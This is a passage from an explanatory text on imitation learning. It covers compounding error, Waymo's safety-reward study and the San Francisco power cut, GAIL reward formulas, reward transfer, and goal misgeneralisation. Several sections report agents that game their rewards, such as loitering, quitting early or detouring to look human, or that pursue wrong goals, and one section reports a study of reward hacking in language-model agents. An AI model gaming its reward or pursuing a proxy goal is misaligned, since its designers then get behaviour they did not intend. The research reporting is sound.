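These guarantees depend on how often the imitator exactly matches the expert, which makes sense for words or buttons. Steering angles are continuous, however, so an imitator that turns the wheel 2.31 degrees when the expert turns it 2.30 counts as failing to match. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example of a learner that gets ever closer to the expert as it sees more data but still almost never matches exactly, so its ε is 1 and the earlier limits are useless.

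They also prove that small errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of a small nudge dies away quickly. Their examples are stable both when left alone and when the expert is in control. But if the imitator is smooth and any randomness in its actions does not depend on the situation, its error in use after T steps can be at least proportional to 1.05^T times the typical training error, up to a cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

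The proof uses two systems that the imitator cannot distinguish using the recordings. The expert keeps each one stable, but her way of controlling either would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a poor imitation of her. Any attempt to copy her can destabilise one of the two systems. In a simulation of a system like this, doing nothing or acting at random gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because those errors did not build up.

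This is a worst-case result and does not show how often real vehicles behave like these examples. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain imitation avoids the problem if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. More complex policies can also avoid it in their examples with stable systems. But if a system may be unstable when left alone, in some cases no learning method can keep errors from growing exponentially using only the expert's ordinary recordings.

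*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics engineers already use. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before using new observations. This gives a stable system time to settle before the imitator's errors can affect its next decision. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable when left alone.

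The other remedy is to add small random disturbances, or noise, to the expert's actions while she demonstrates, so that the recordings show how she corrects them. Engineers do not have to keep returning to her with new questions. The method also works in systems that are unstable on their own, provided the expert keeps them stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as more complicated methods that go back to the expert.

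The chunking proof assumes a kind of stability that a car lacks. If a car points slightly towards the kerb and nobody corrects the wheel, it keeps moving further out of its lane. Engineers may be able to get round this by having the policy choose target positions for a conventional controller to follow. Long chunks also delay the response to new information, such as a child stepping into the road. Adding noise to demonstrations seems more suitable for driving, at least in a simulator, but learning to return to its lane after small disturbances does not teach a car what to do when the traffic lights fail.

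### Adding a safety reward

Engineers can also tell the car directly that some outcomes are bad. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led by the driverless-car company Waymo, combined imitation with a simple safety reward. They used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. The agent maximises

E[ Σ γ^t · R ] + λ · E[ log π(a|s) ]

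The first term is the safety reward R that the agent collects in simulation, where γ gives later rewards less weight. The second is the log-probability that its policy π assigns to the human driver's action a in a recorded situation s, and λ sets how much imitation counts. Both terms guide the agent in situations with many recordings, but it learns mostly from the safety reward in situations with few or none. The 2026 self-play driving agent, by contrast, still receives a penalty in those situations for departing from its imitator.

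The safety reward has two parts, both based on distance. The first penalises the car for coming within 1 metre of another vehicle, and the penalty grows to 1 point as the gap closes to zero. The second penalises the car for being less than 1 metre inside the road, and the penalty is 1 point at the edge and 2 points at a metre or more off the road. The reward does not cover traffic rules or comfort, so the agent has to learn these from people.

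Lu and colleagues used a classifier to rank the segments by difficulty. It predicted whether one of Waymo's internal planners would have a collision or near miss when it drove a segment again in simulation. They trained it on about 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples labelled by people, then used its scores to select the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate set of 4 million segments. Difficulty served as a stand-in for rarity, which is hard to measure directly.

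The researchers compared the combined agent with behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning on the safety reward alone, and adversarial imitation, which trains the agent against a discriminator. On the hardest segments, the three methods that use imitation did best when trained on the hardest 10%, while the agent that used only the safety reward did slightly better when trained on the hardest 1%. The failure rates below are the percentages of test segments in which an agent trained on the hardest 10% hit something or left the road. The last column compares the agent's distance along the route with the human driver's.

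| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of driving segments, the combined agent failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Over all segments, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often than the combined agent, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The safety reward therefore helped most where imitation was weakest. Training on only the hardest 1% raised behaviour cloning's failure rate on those segments to 7.66%, so training only on difficult cases is a poor substitute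 for having plenty of data.

It is hard to estimate real crash rates from these simulated ones because the other vehicles and pedestrians replay their recorded movements and cannot react. A recorded car may therefore drive into an agent that slows down more than the human driver did. In a small sample, this happened in 15 of the combined agent's 40 failures and 6 of 40 for adversarial imitation. Real drivers might have avoided some of those collisions, but they might also have caused others.

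Even the hardest 1% are situations that a human driver met and recorded. Lu and colleagues did not test how the agent would handle a situation missing from the recordings, where the safety reward might be a poor guide. For example, a car that stops at an unfamiliar junction and never moves again loses no points under this reward as long as nothing comes within a metre of it. Imitation normally keeps the agent moving, but it gives little guidance in a situation nobody recorded. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress made the agent cover more distance without making it much less safe, but a large one made it perform worse.

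### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers switched off traffic lights across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

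Waymo gave its own explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had designed its driving system to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn to cross, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it goes. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some cars waited for a response and added to congestion on streets that were already overloaded.

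Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in the early days of its service, and it reports that they worked well in smaller power cuts. An invented example shows why they could fail in a large one. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars normally send 5, so they rarely have to wait. If a power cut raises requests to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes there are 300 unanswered requests, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes. A test with one car at one dark junction would miss this, because the car would get a quick answer and drive on.

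Waymo's account does not support treating the stalled cars as an example of imitation failing outside its training data. In the account, Waymo does not explain how it trains its driving system, whether the system learned the four-way-stop rule from people or engineers wrote it in, or what makes a car ask for confirmation. Waymo also does not connect the cars to the method that Lu and colleagues tested. The account omits the number of requests, the length of the waits and who answers the requests, though the backlog suggests that a limited number of people do.

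The power cut does test a fleet's reliance on human help. Asking for help is a sensible way to handle an unfamiliar situation, and theories of imitators that ask for help usually assume that somebody will answer. But one event can confuse hundreds of cars at once, and help may be slowest to arrive when so many need it. Waiting is a cautious choice for one car on a quiet street, but it can do harm when many cars wait on blocked roads that emergency vehicles may need.

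As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Better information should reduce unnecessary requests for help. But if cars also need less certainty before they cross, fewer of their mistakes will get a second check. The update also covers only power cuts, so another kind of emergency could still make many cars ask for help at once.

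## Rewarding an agent for looking human

Unlike DAgger, adversarial imitation needs no expert to label the agent's mistakes, because a discriminator scores whatever the agent does. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version, called GAIL for short. It is a loop:

1. The agent acts for a while with its current policy, and the program stores each step, meaning a situation and the action the agent chose in it.
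2. The program compares these steps with recorded steps from the demonstrator. It adjusts the discriminator a little, so that its output D (the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator) rises on the demonstrator's steps and falls on the agent's.
3. The program turns D into a reward for each of the agent's steps, and reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn more of it over a whole episode. A limit on the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one keeps a noisy estimate from ruining the policy in one update.
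4. The agent acts again with the new policy.

Let p be the share of the demonstrator's steps in which it takes a certain action in a certain situation, and q the agent's share. The best possible discriminator outputs D = p/(p + q). If human drivers spend 2% of their steps braking before bends and the agent spends 1%, D is 0.67, and Ho and Ermon's reward, −ln(1 − D), is 1.10 for each of those steps. If the agent spends 4% of its steps braking there, D drops to 0.33 and the reward to 0.41. When the agent matches the demonstrator exactly, D is 0.5 everywhere.

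The agent maximises its total reward over an episode, so a steering error that leads somewhere unfamiliar also reduces its later reward. This makes compounding error less of a problem. On a simulated humanoid robot, Ho and Ermon found that GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Behaviour cloning did need less data on one easier task, a simulated arm. GAIL can learn from as few as 200 recorded steps but may need up to 25 million practice steps of its own, according to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018).

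### Formulas that reward stalling or quitting

Engineers can turn D into a reward in several ways, and the choice of formula can produce odd behaviour even if the discriminator works well.

Suppose an episode ends when the agent finishes its task, when it gives up, or after 1,000 steps. An agent that finishes takes 50 steps and looks human enough to get D = 0.5 at every step. One that wanders gets D = 0.1. The table shows the episode totals for three common rewards. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used the last one in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

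| Reward per step | Wander for 1,000 steps | Finish in 50 steps | Quit after 1 step at D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 105 | 35 | 0.1 |
| ln D | −2,303 | −35 | −2.3 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2,197 | 0 | −2.2 |

The first formula never gives a negative reward, so an agent can make up for looking unnatural by going on for longer. Here, wandering earns three times as much as finishing. The second never gives a positive reward, so the agent does best to quit at once. The third ranks these behaviours correctly here, but it can still make quitting the better choice early in training. A beginner that cannot get D above 0.1 loses 110 points by working for 50 steps and only 2.2 by quitting. Kostrikov and colleagues describe early quitting as common with this formula.

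These totals count every step equally, whereas most systems give later rewards less weight. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, clumsy wandering earns about 10.5 under the first formula and finishing earns about 27, so the agent should finish. But an agent that wanders in a slightly more human way, at D = 0.3, earns about 36, which is more than it would get by finishing.

It might seem that the discriminator would soon learn to spot the loitering. Kostrikov and colleagues show with a tiny example that this need not solve the problem. The demonstrator goes from a start to a middle point and on to the goal. The agent goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. Give it a perfect discriminator:

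- Half of the demonstrator's steps and half of the agent's go from the start to the middle, so D = 0.5 and each one earns 0.69.
- The last step makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3 and it earns 1.10.
- The demonstrator never steps back, so D = 0 and that step earns nothing.

With a discount of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the direct route 1.78. The step back earns no reward, but it lets the agent repeat a step that looks human. The direct route earns more only if the discount is below about 0.73, and an agent with that discount would give little weight to rewards ten steps away.

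The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant D = 0.5, so the robot received a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it did. Without demonstrations, it reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and beat behaviour cloning. A good result for adversarial imitation on this task could therefore come partly from rewarding the robot for staying upright.

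### Scoring what happens after the end

The usual code assigns a value of zero to the end of an episode, which encourages the agent to end the episode if the reward for each step is negative and to prolong it if the reward is positive. Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial "ended" state, marked by a flag, to both the demonstrator's recordings and the agent's. The discriminator then learns a score for this state as it does for any other.

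In the example with a discount of 0.99, an agent that finishes properly and then stays in the ended state at D = 0.5 receives a total reward of about 69 under −ln(1 − D), compared with 36 for loitering. Quitting also loses its advantage under ln D. An agent that quits at once spends more time in the ended state than the demonstrator does, so D falls there and the reward becomes more negative.

The correction mattered when people gave the demonstrations. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and guided a simulated robot arm to a block, or had it push one block next to another. An agent trained on 600 of these demonstrations, with −ln(1 − D) as its reward and no correction, failed completely. The full algorithm, which has the correction and uses the third formula in the table, learned quickly from the same sort of data. Unlike the block-stacking robot, this arm could do what the people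 did, but it failed because of how engineers had set up its reward.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* supports this with a much larger comparison, covering more than 500,000 trained agents on ten tasks. In the five tasks where better behaviour leads to longer episodes, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but adding the ended state removed that advantage.

### Situations that nobody has visited

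The correction deals with endings, but it gives the discriminator no information about emergencies. In the burst-tyre example, if the agent has had a burst tyre in training and no recorded driver has, then p = 0 and the best possible discriminator outputs D = 0 for everything the agent does afterwards, so careful braking and full throttle score the same. The agent may learn to avoid burst tyres, if it can, but not how to handle one.

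If neither the agent nor the drivers have had a burst tyre, p/(p + q) is 0/0, and the data don't determine the network's score. Training corrects some bad scores. If the network rates a skid as very human, the agent will skid more, those skids will enter the discriminator's data as the agent's own, and D will fall for skids. But this correction only happens if the agent tries the skid during training, so it no longer works once somebody freezes the discriminator to use it later.

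When D is uninformative, the agent's behaviour also depends on the reward formula. Suppose D is 0.1 whatever the car does after the tyre bursts, and a crash ends the episode. With ln D and no correction for endings, 50 steps of careful recovery score −115 points, while an immediate crash scores −2.3. With −ln(1 − D), the agent would instead gain by prolonging the emergency. This example is hypothetical, and a collision penalty like the one Lu and colleagues added would change the totals, but it suggests that the formula matters most in situations the human data don't cover.

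### Why a used reward may not train a new agent

Engineers could reuse a good reward for human-like behaviour to train a better agent later, or a robot with a different body. Discriminators are poorly suited to this. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, and as Fu and colleagues point out, a new agent can learn nothing from a reward that is the same for every action.

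Training rarely gets that far, but the discriminator has a second problem. It always trains against the latest version of the agent, and neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained on. To test for this, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, ran GAIL on the simulated robot HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They also trained another agent on the task's true reward and recorded it at every stage, from hopeless to good. Each saved discriminator then scored all the recordings. The early discriminators were good at picking out the poor running, but the late ones gave it higher rewards than they gave good running.

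A discriminator from late in training would therefore reward a beginner agent for running badly. The beginner's flailing is effectively outside the discriminator's training distribution, because the agent it trained against stopped flailing long ago.

### The ant with two disabled legs

A reward can also depend too closely on the body and surroundings in which an agent learned it. Suppose a demonstrator walks round the left end of a wall to reach a goal. A reward for reaching the goal and a reward for following the left-hand path both explain this, and they produce the same behaviour until somebody moves the wall. In general, if Φ is any function of the situation, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from situation s to s′ (where γ is the discount) leaves the best policy unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell from demonstrations alone which of these rewards the demonstrator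 actually has.

Fu and colleagues tackle this by changing what is inside the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The program already has π(a|s), the policy's probability for the action, so the network only has to learn f. When the agent matches the demonstrator, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but f equals ln π(a|s), which varies from action to action and so preserves some information. The function h is meant to absorb the part of the reward that depends on the particular surroundings, leaving g, which depends only on the situation. Engineers can then discard the rest and train a new agent on g.

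The tests used demonstrations from a trained policy, not from people. In the first test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers then moved the wall to block the old route. Only the agents that trained on g found the new route consistently.

In the second test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. This made the affected joints about 150 times harder to move, according to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020). A new agent trained on g in the damaged body turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. It averaged 130 over five runs, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL learned was nearly perfect in the healthy body, but it did not move the damaged ant forwards and scored −59.

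This comparison is a little unfair to GAIL, because its policy got no further training, whereas the other agent could practise in the new body. Still, copying how an intact ant moves was useless to an injured one. The other agent was rewarded for where the ant ended up, so it could find another way of moving, but this took practice. A car with a burst tyre has a second or two to respond, so even an excellent reward would help only if engineers had already used it to train the car with burst tyres.

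Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance. On the healthy ant, the version that scored only situations reached 1,089 points, compared with 1,239 for a version that also scored actions. On HalfCheetah the gap was much wider, 892 against 1,840. Arnob notes the same conflict between the best set-up for imitation and the best for transfer. It would matter if the aim were to drive like a person, which includes how the driver brakes as well as where the car stops.

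### Averaging old discriminators

Luo and colleagues keep actions in the reward and try to fix its other weaknesses. To counter forgetting, they save discriminators throughout training and average their rewards, so an unskilled agent still gets useful scores from the early ones. To make the reward depend less on the surroundings, they pass situations and actions through encoders, which are networks trained to discard information about what will happen next.

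They then changed the gravity in four simulated robot tasks to values between 5.3 and 18.0 metres per second squared (Earth's is about 9.8) and trained new agents on each learned reward. After every update, they checked whether the policy that scored higher on the learned reward, old or new, also scored higher on the true reward. The table gives the share of updates for which it did.

| Robot | GAIL | Fu and colleagues, situations only | Averaged discriminators |
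|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

GAIL's reward for the ant was less accurate than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Agents trained on the averaged reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, while agents trained on the other learned rewards failed to learn. The method of Fu and colleagues had succeeded with the disabled ant, so its result here is disappointing. Luo and colleagues think the method's assumption that the true reward doesn't depend on actions is too strict for many tasks.

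Both changes seem to be necessary. Without the pressure to discard information, HalfCheetah still learned under normal gravity but learned nothing under altered gravity. Too much pressure also hurt, because the encoders threw away useful information. Stronger gravity is a fairly mild change, since the robots still had all of their legs and there was no limit on how long they could practise.

### Frozen rewards learned from comparisons

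The same weakness appears in rewards that do not come from a discriminator. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied reward models that learn from comparisons between pairs of short clips. A program, rather than a person, picked the preferred clip at random, with odds that favoured the one with more true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how well each agent did.

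One agent, the sampler, trains while the reward model is still learning, and its behaviour supplies the clips. The researchers then freeze the reward model and use it to train a new agent, the relearner, from scratch. Most earlier work reported only how well the sampler performed.

On HalfCheetah, the researchers trained each reward model on 2,000 comparisons and varied the sampler's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount, they trained ten reward models and five relearners per model. Samplers that practised longer performed better, but the relearners trained with the resulting reward models performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-practised sampler produces almost only good clips. The reward model would then learn to tell good running from slightly better running, but would get few examples of how a robot goes from bad to good, which a beginner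 needs.

The problem was easier to observe directly in a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle and a narrow gap in the wall. The agent earned points for staying in the inside half. The sampler mostly stayed there, so the clips showed little of the outside half, and the reward model sometimes gave squares there very high scores for no reason. Some relearners did better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, scoring near zero.

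Averaging the scores of five reward models, each trained on a different random resampling of the comparisons, fixed this. The models tend to give different scores where their training data offers little guidance, so averaging reduces the effect of a wild score from any one of them. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' own scores hardly changed, so those scores alone would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

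The evidence is limited because McKinney and colleagues used simple tasks, and in another small grid, extra practice for the sampler did not harm the relearners. They do not claim that averaging would work as well in larger systems. But retraining is a useful test because it puts a new agent in situations that the first one no longer encountered. It can expose errors in a reward before anybody relies on it, which is different from watching for over-optimisation while a single agent trains.

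The problem would remain even with better labels. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model trained directly on the true reward, using recordings of an expert in a small grid world. The model closely matched the true reward on those recordings but had learned a different rule. In a changed version of the world, that rule would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, leaving it with a true score of zero.

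### Demonstrations from real people

The demonstrations for GAIL and for the disabled ant came from other trained programs, which can conveniently produce any number of consistent recordings. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* tests whether results from such recordings also hold for human demonstrations, using two tasks in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers in a nail.

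The choices that worked best with recordings from programs often did not work best with recordings from people. The third formula in the earlier table was best for program recordings, while −ln(1 − D) was best for human ones. Telling the discriminator which actions the demonstrator chose usually improved results with program recordings but worsened them with human recordings. Human recordings also required smaller discriminators and stronger measures against overfitting, probably because a large network can learn one person's quirks.

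People pause to think, and a discriminator can reward the pause as readily as the hammering. The people in these recordings could also stop as soon as they thought they had finished, whereas the agent always had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so, like the block-stacking robot, it could not match them exactly. This may be why −ln(1 − D) did better, since it corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite, while the third formula corresponds to KL(agent‖people), which can be infinite. This explanation is only plausible, because the evidence comes from just two tasks. The study does give a good reason to distrust claims about human-like behaviour that are based on agents that imitate software.

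Imitating people can work well when there is enough data. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the AI company DeepMind built a virtual playroom full of toys and furniture. One person typed a request, such as for an object, and another carried it out. The researchers collected 610,608 of these episodes, about two years of interaction, with requests worded in 320,144 different ways.

The researchers began with imitation because rating an untrained agent wastes people's time. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person must watch about a thousand failures to see anything worth rewarding. The agents first learned to predict people's actions. Further training used ideas from inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods from which Ho and Ermon derived GAIL, to make interactions between agents more like those between people. People who watched the agents or played with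 them judged the results. Interactive training and some additional learning tasks improved the agents' behaviour beyond what imitating actions alone achieved. The agents could also do some things that were not literally in the recordings.

That is real generalisation, and the playroom made it easier. Each episode had a new room with different furniture and toys, so the recordings varied a lot, but only in ordinary ways. Nobody had to deal with an emergency, and an agent that picked up the wrong toy did no harm.

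## An agent that keeps following a bad guide

The agents trained against a discriminator copied a demonstrator because copying earned them reward, but an agent can also learn to copy without being rewarded for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned to follow an expert round a course. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always went the wrong way, the agent followed that guide too, although it could observe that it was losing points.

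The agent, MEDAL-ADR, moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order that the program picks at random for each episode and doesn't reveal. The agent gains points for reaching the correct next sphere and loses points for reaching a wrong one. Only its own visits count, and its observations include its past rewards.

In training, a scripted bot sometimes accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the correct order, but it could disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order and carry on alone. This strategy is sensible because following the bot avoids all the wrong visits that guessing would involve. With five spheres, an agent that guesses without repeating its mistakes would make about five wrong visits on its first round (on average 2 before it finds the first sphere,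 then 1.5, 1 and 0.5). The training also required the network to predict where the bot was, which probably helped it learn to follow, but following itself earned no reward.

For the test, Shah and colleagues kept the bot present for the whole episode and varied its behaviour. One bot was still an expert, one moved at random, and an "anti-expert" always went to an incorrect next sphere. They ran the agent with each bot 100 times on courses with five spheres and measured the agent's score. With the anti-expert, the agent did far worse than a random policy. An agent that stood still or wandered would usually have scored 0 or 1, but this one kept following the bot and collecting penalties.

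If the agent had left its guide and explored, it would have been penalized for about five mistakes and then known the correct order. It probably kept following because the guide was never wrong in training, so the agent never had the chance to learn that a penalty could mean the guide was bad.

### A correct reward and a wrong aim

The reward was correct throughout. It penalised every wrong sphere and never rewarded copying itself. The agent failed because it had learned to go where its partner went instead of learning to visit the spheres in order. While the partner was an expert, both aims brought the same reward, so the training reward did not favour either one.

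Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent that did well in training shows it in a new situation if two things are true:

1. It still has the abilities it needs to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour doesn't achieve that goal, but does achieve some other goal well.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" counts an agent as able to do a task if it needs only a little extra tuning compared with learning the task from scratch. Goal misgeneralisation differs from a faulty reward, under which an agent can behave badly and still score well.

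An agent can face a new situation just because an episode lasts longer than those it trained on. In another of their experiments, an agent collects apples in a grid while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Its success in destroying the monsters took it outside the training distribution, unlike in compounding error, where an agent's mistakes do this. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

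The failure doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with exactly two unknown values, in which the computer asks for each value before answering. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still output a question about the value of 6.

### The coin at the end of the level

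Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

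They then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often, so it may have influenced them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm, and their agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible.

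Agents missed a moved coin much less often when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) had posted an earlier version of these results on LessWrong as *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, and one commenter read the chart as showing that 2% cut the failures to a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each level, and their agents learned to find coins anywhere.

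### Telling a wrong aim from a lost skill

An agent may also do badly in a new situation because it no longer knows how to act there. To show how this differs from following a bad guide, Shah and colleagues turned MEDAL-ADR's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When it followed the anti-expert, it was still very good at getting past obstacles, but it did more damage than the stuck agent because it kept reaching wrong spheres.

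Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of the path τ an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) · η(d)

The first formula calculates how likely the path would be for an agent pursuing each possible goal R, then averages these likelihoods using weights η set in advance. The second does the same for "devices" d, which are fixed rules for reacting to whatever is directly ahead. If the agent earns little reward but the first average is larger than the second, it is probably pursuing a wrong goal.

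The researchers tried this test on a grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced the paths that led to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers had generated these paths with scripts, so the result shows only that the test works on clear cases. They also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

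Language-model agents explain their moves in words, which can help separate what an agent is able to do from what it is trying to do. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, on text versions of small grid worlds. One grid is used to test whether an agent avoids a tile that can shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the best possible safety score, but only because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

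Another grid changes the layout around a pool of lava. GPT-5-mini averaged −34 there, when about 40 was possible. In one episode it went round the lava safely, but in another it wrongly concluded that it was in line with a gap and moved towards the lava. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to unreliable spatial reasoning, which is a failure of skill. A reader could not have learned this from the score alone, or learned from Qwen's score that it had misunderstood.

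### Is the goal only an observer's description?

Shah and colleagues explain a system's behaviour as if it had goals, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They don't claim that a network contains anything like a goal or a desire. One objection is that the goal is then only the observer's description, and that many descriptions fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might be trying to reach the end of the level, touch the wall or move right.

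Langosco and colleagues tested two of these descriptions by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so "move right" fits better than "touch the wall". The agent also has a second component, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different things, which supports the objection that there may be no single goal to find.

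Whether a goal is wrong also depends on what the designers wanted. In one maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour.

Even so, a description of a goal is useful if it predicts what the agent will do next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents that had learned to find one or two kinds of coloured shape in mazes. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs of objects.

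They then gave every object a score for each agent. The difference between two objects' scores determines the probability that the agent chooses the higher-scoring one, which is 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each remaining pair. These predictions were correct in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

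These agents had fairly consistent preferences in such unfamiliar mazes, although nothing in their training required it and, as Brown and Young point out, one might naively expect them to act erratically. Agents that had learned to find one object and were then trained on another still favoured features of the first. If this holds more widely, later training with a correct reward may not remove an aim the agent has already learned.

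The evidence is limited to one type of network, with one training run for each sequence of goals, and the agents had already learned to move through mazes. It is still a good answer to the objection, because a description that predicts new choices is useful whether or not the network stores a goal. The evidence also makes erratic behaviour harder to distinguish from a wrong goal. Nobody could have predicted from MEDAL-ADR's training record that it would follow an anti-expert, but its behaviour was easy to predict after one test.

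### How many exceptions training needs

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that the task affects whether a few unusual levels are enough to teach the right goal, so the CoinRun result may not apply to other tasks. The researchers used three mazes. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and there are usually more chests than keys. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the easier substitute required different behaviour.

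With ordinary training, agents in the cheese-in-the-corner and keys mazes kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were exceptions, while agents in the dish maze stopped doing so at 1%.

Including rare exceptions in training may not correct the mouse's behavior. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and each level is worth at most 1 point. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 points of the best possible, the mouse may still run to the corner every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which establishes that the failure can happen but not how often it will. The driving guarantee of Foster and colleagues has the same weakness in rare emergencies.

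The proposed remedy is to train more on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. A mouse that ignores the cheese can lose a whole point on a level where the cheese has moved. A program that selects levels with high regret will therefore pick such levels far more often than 1% of the time, and the mouse has to learn to find the cheese.

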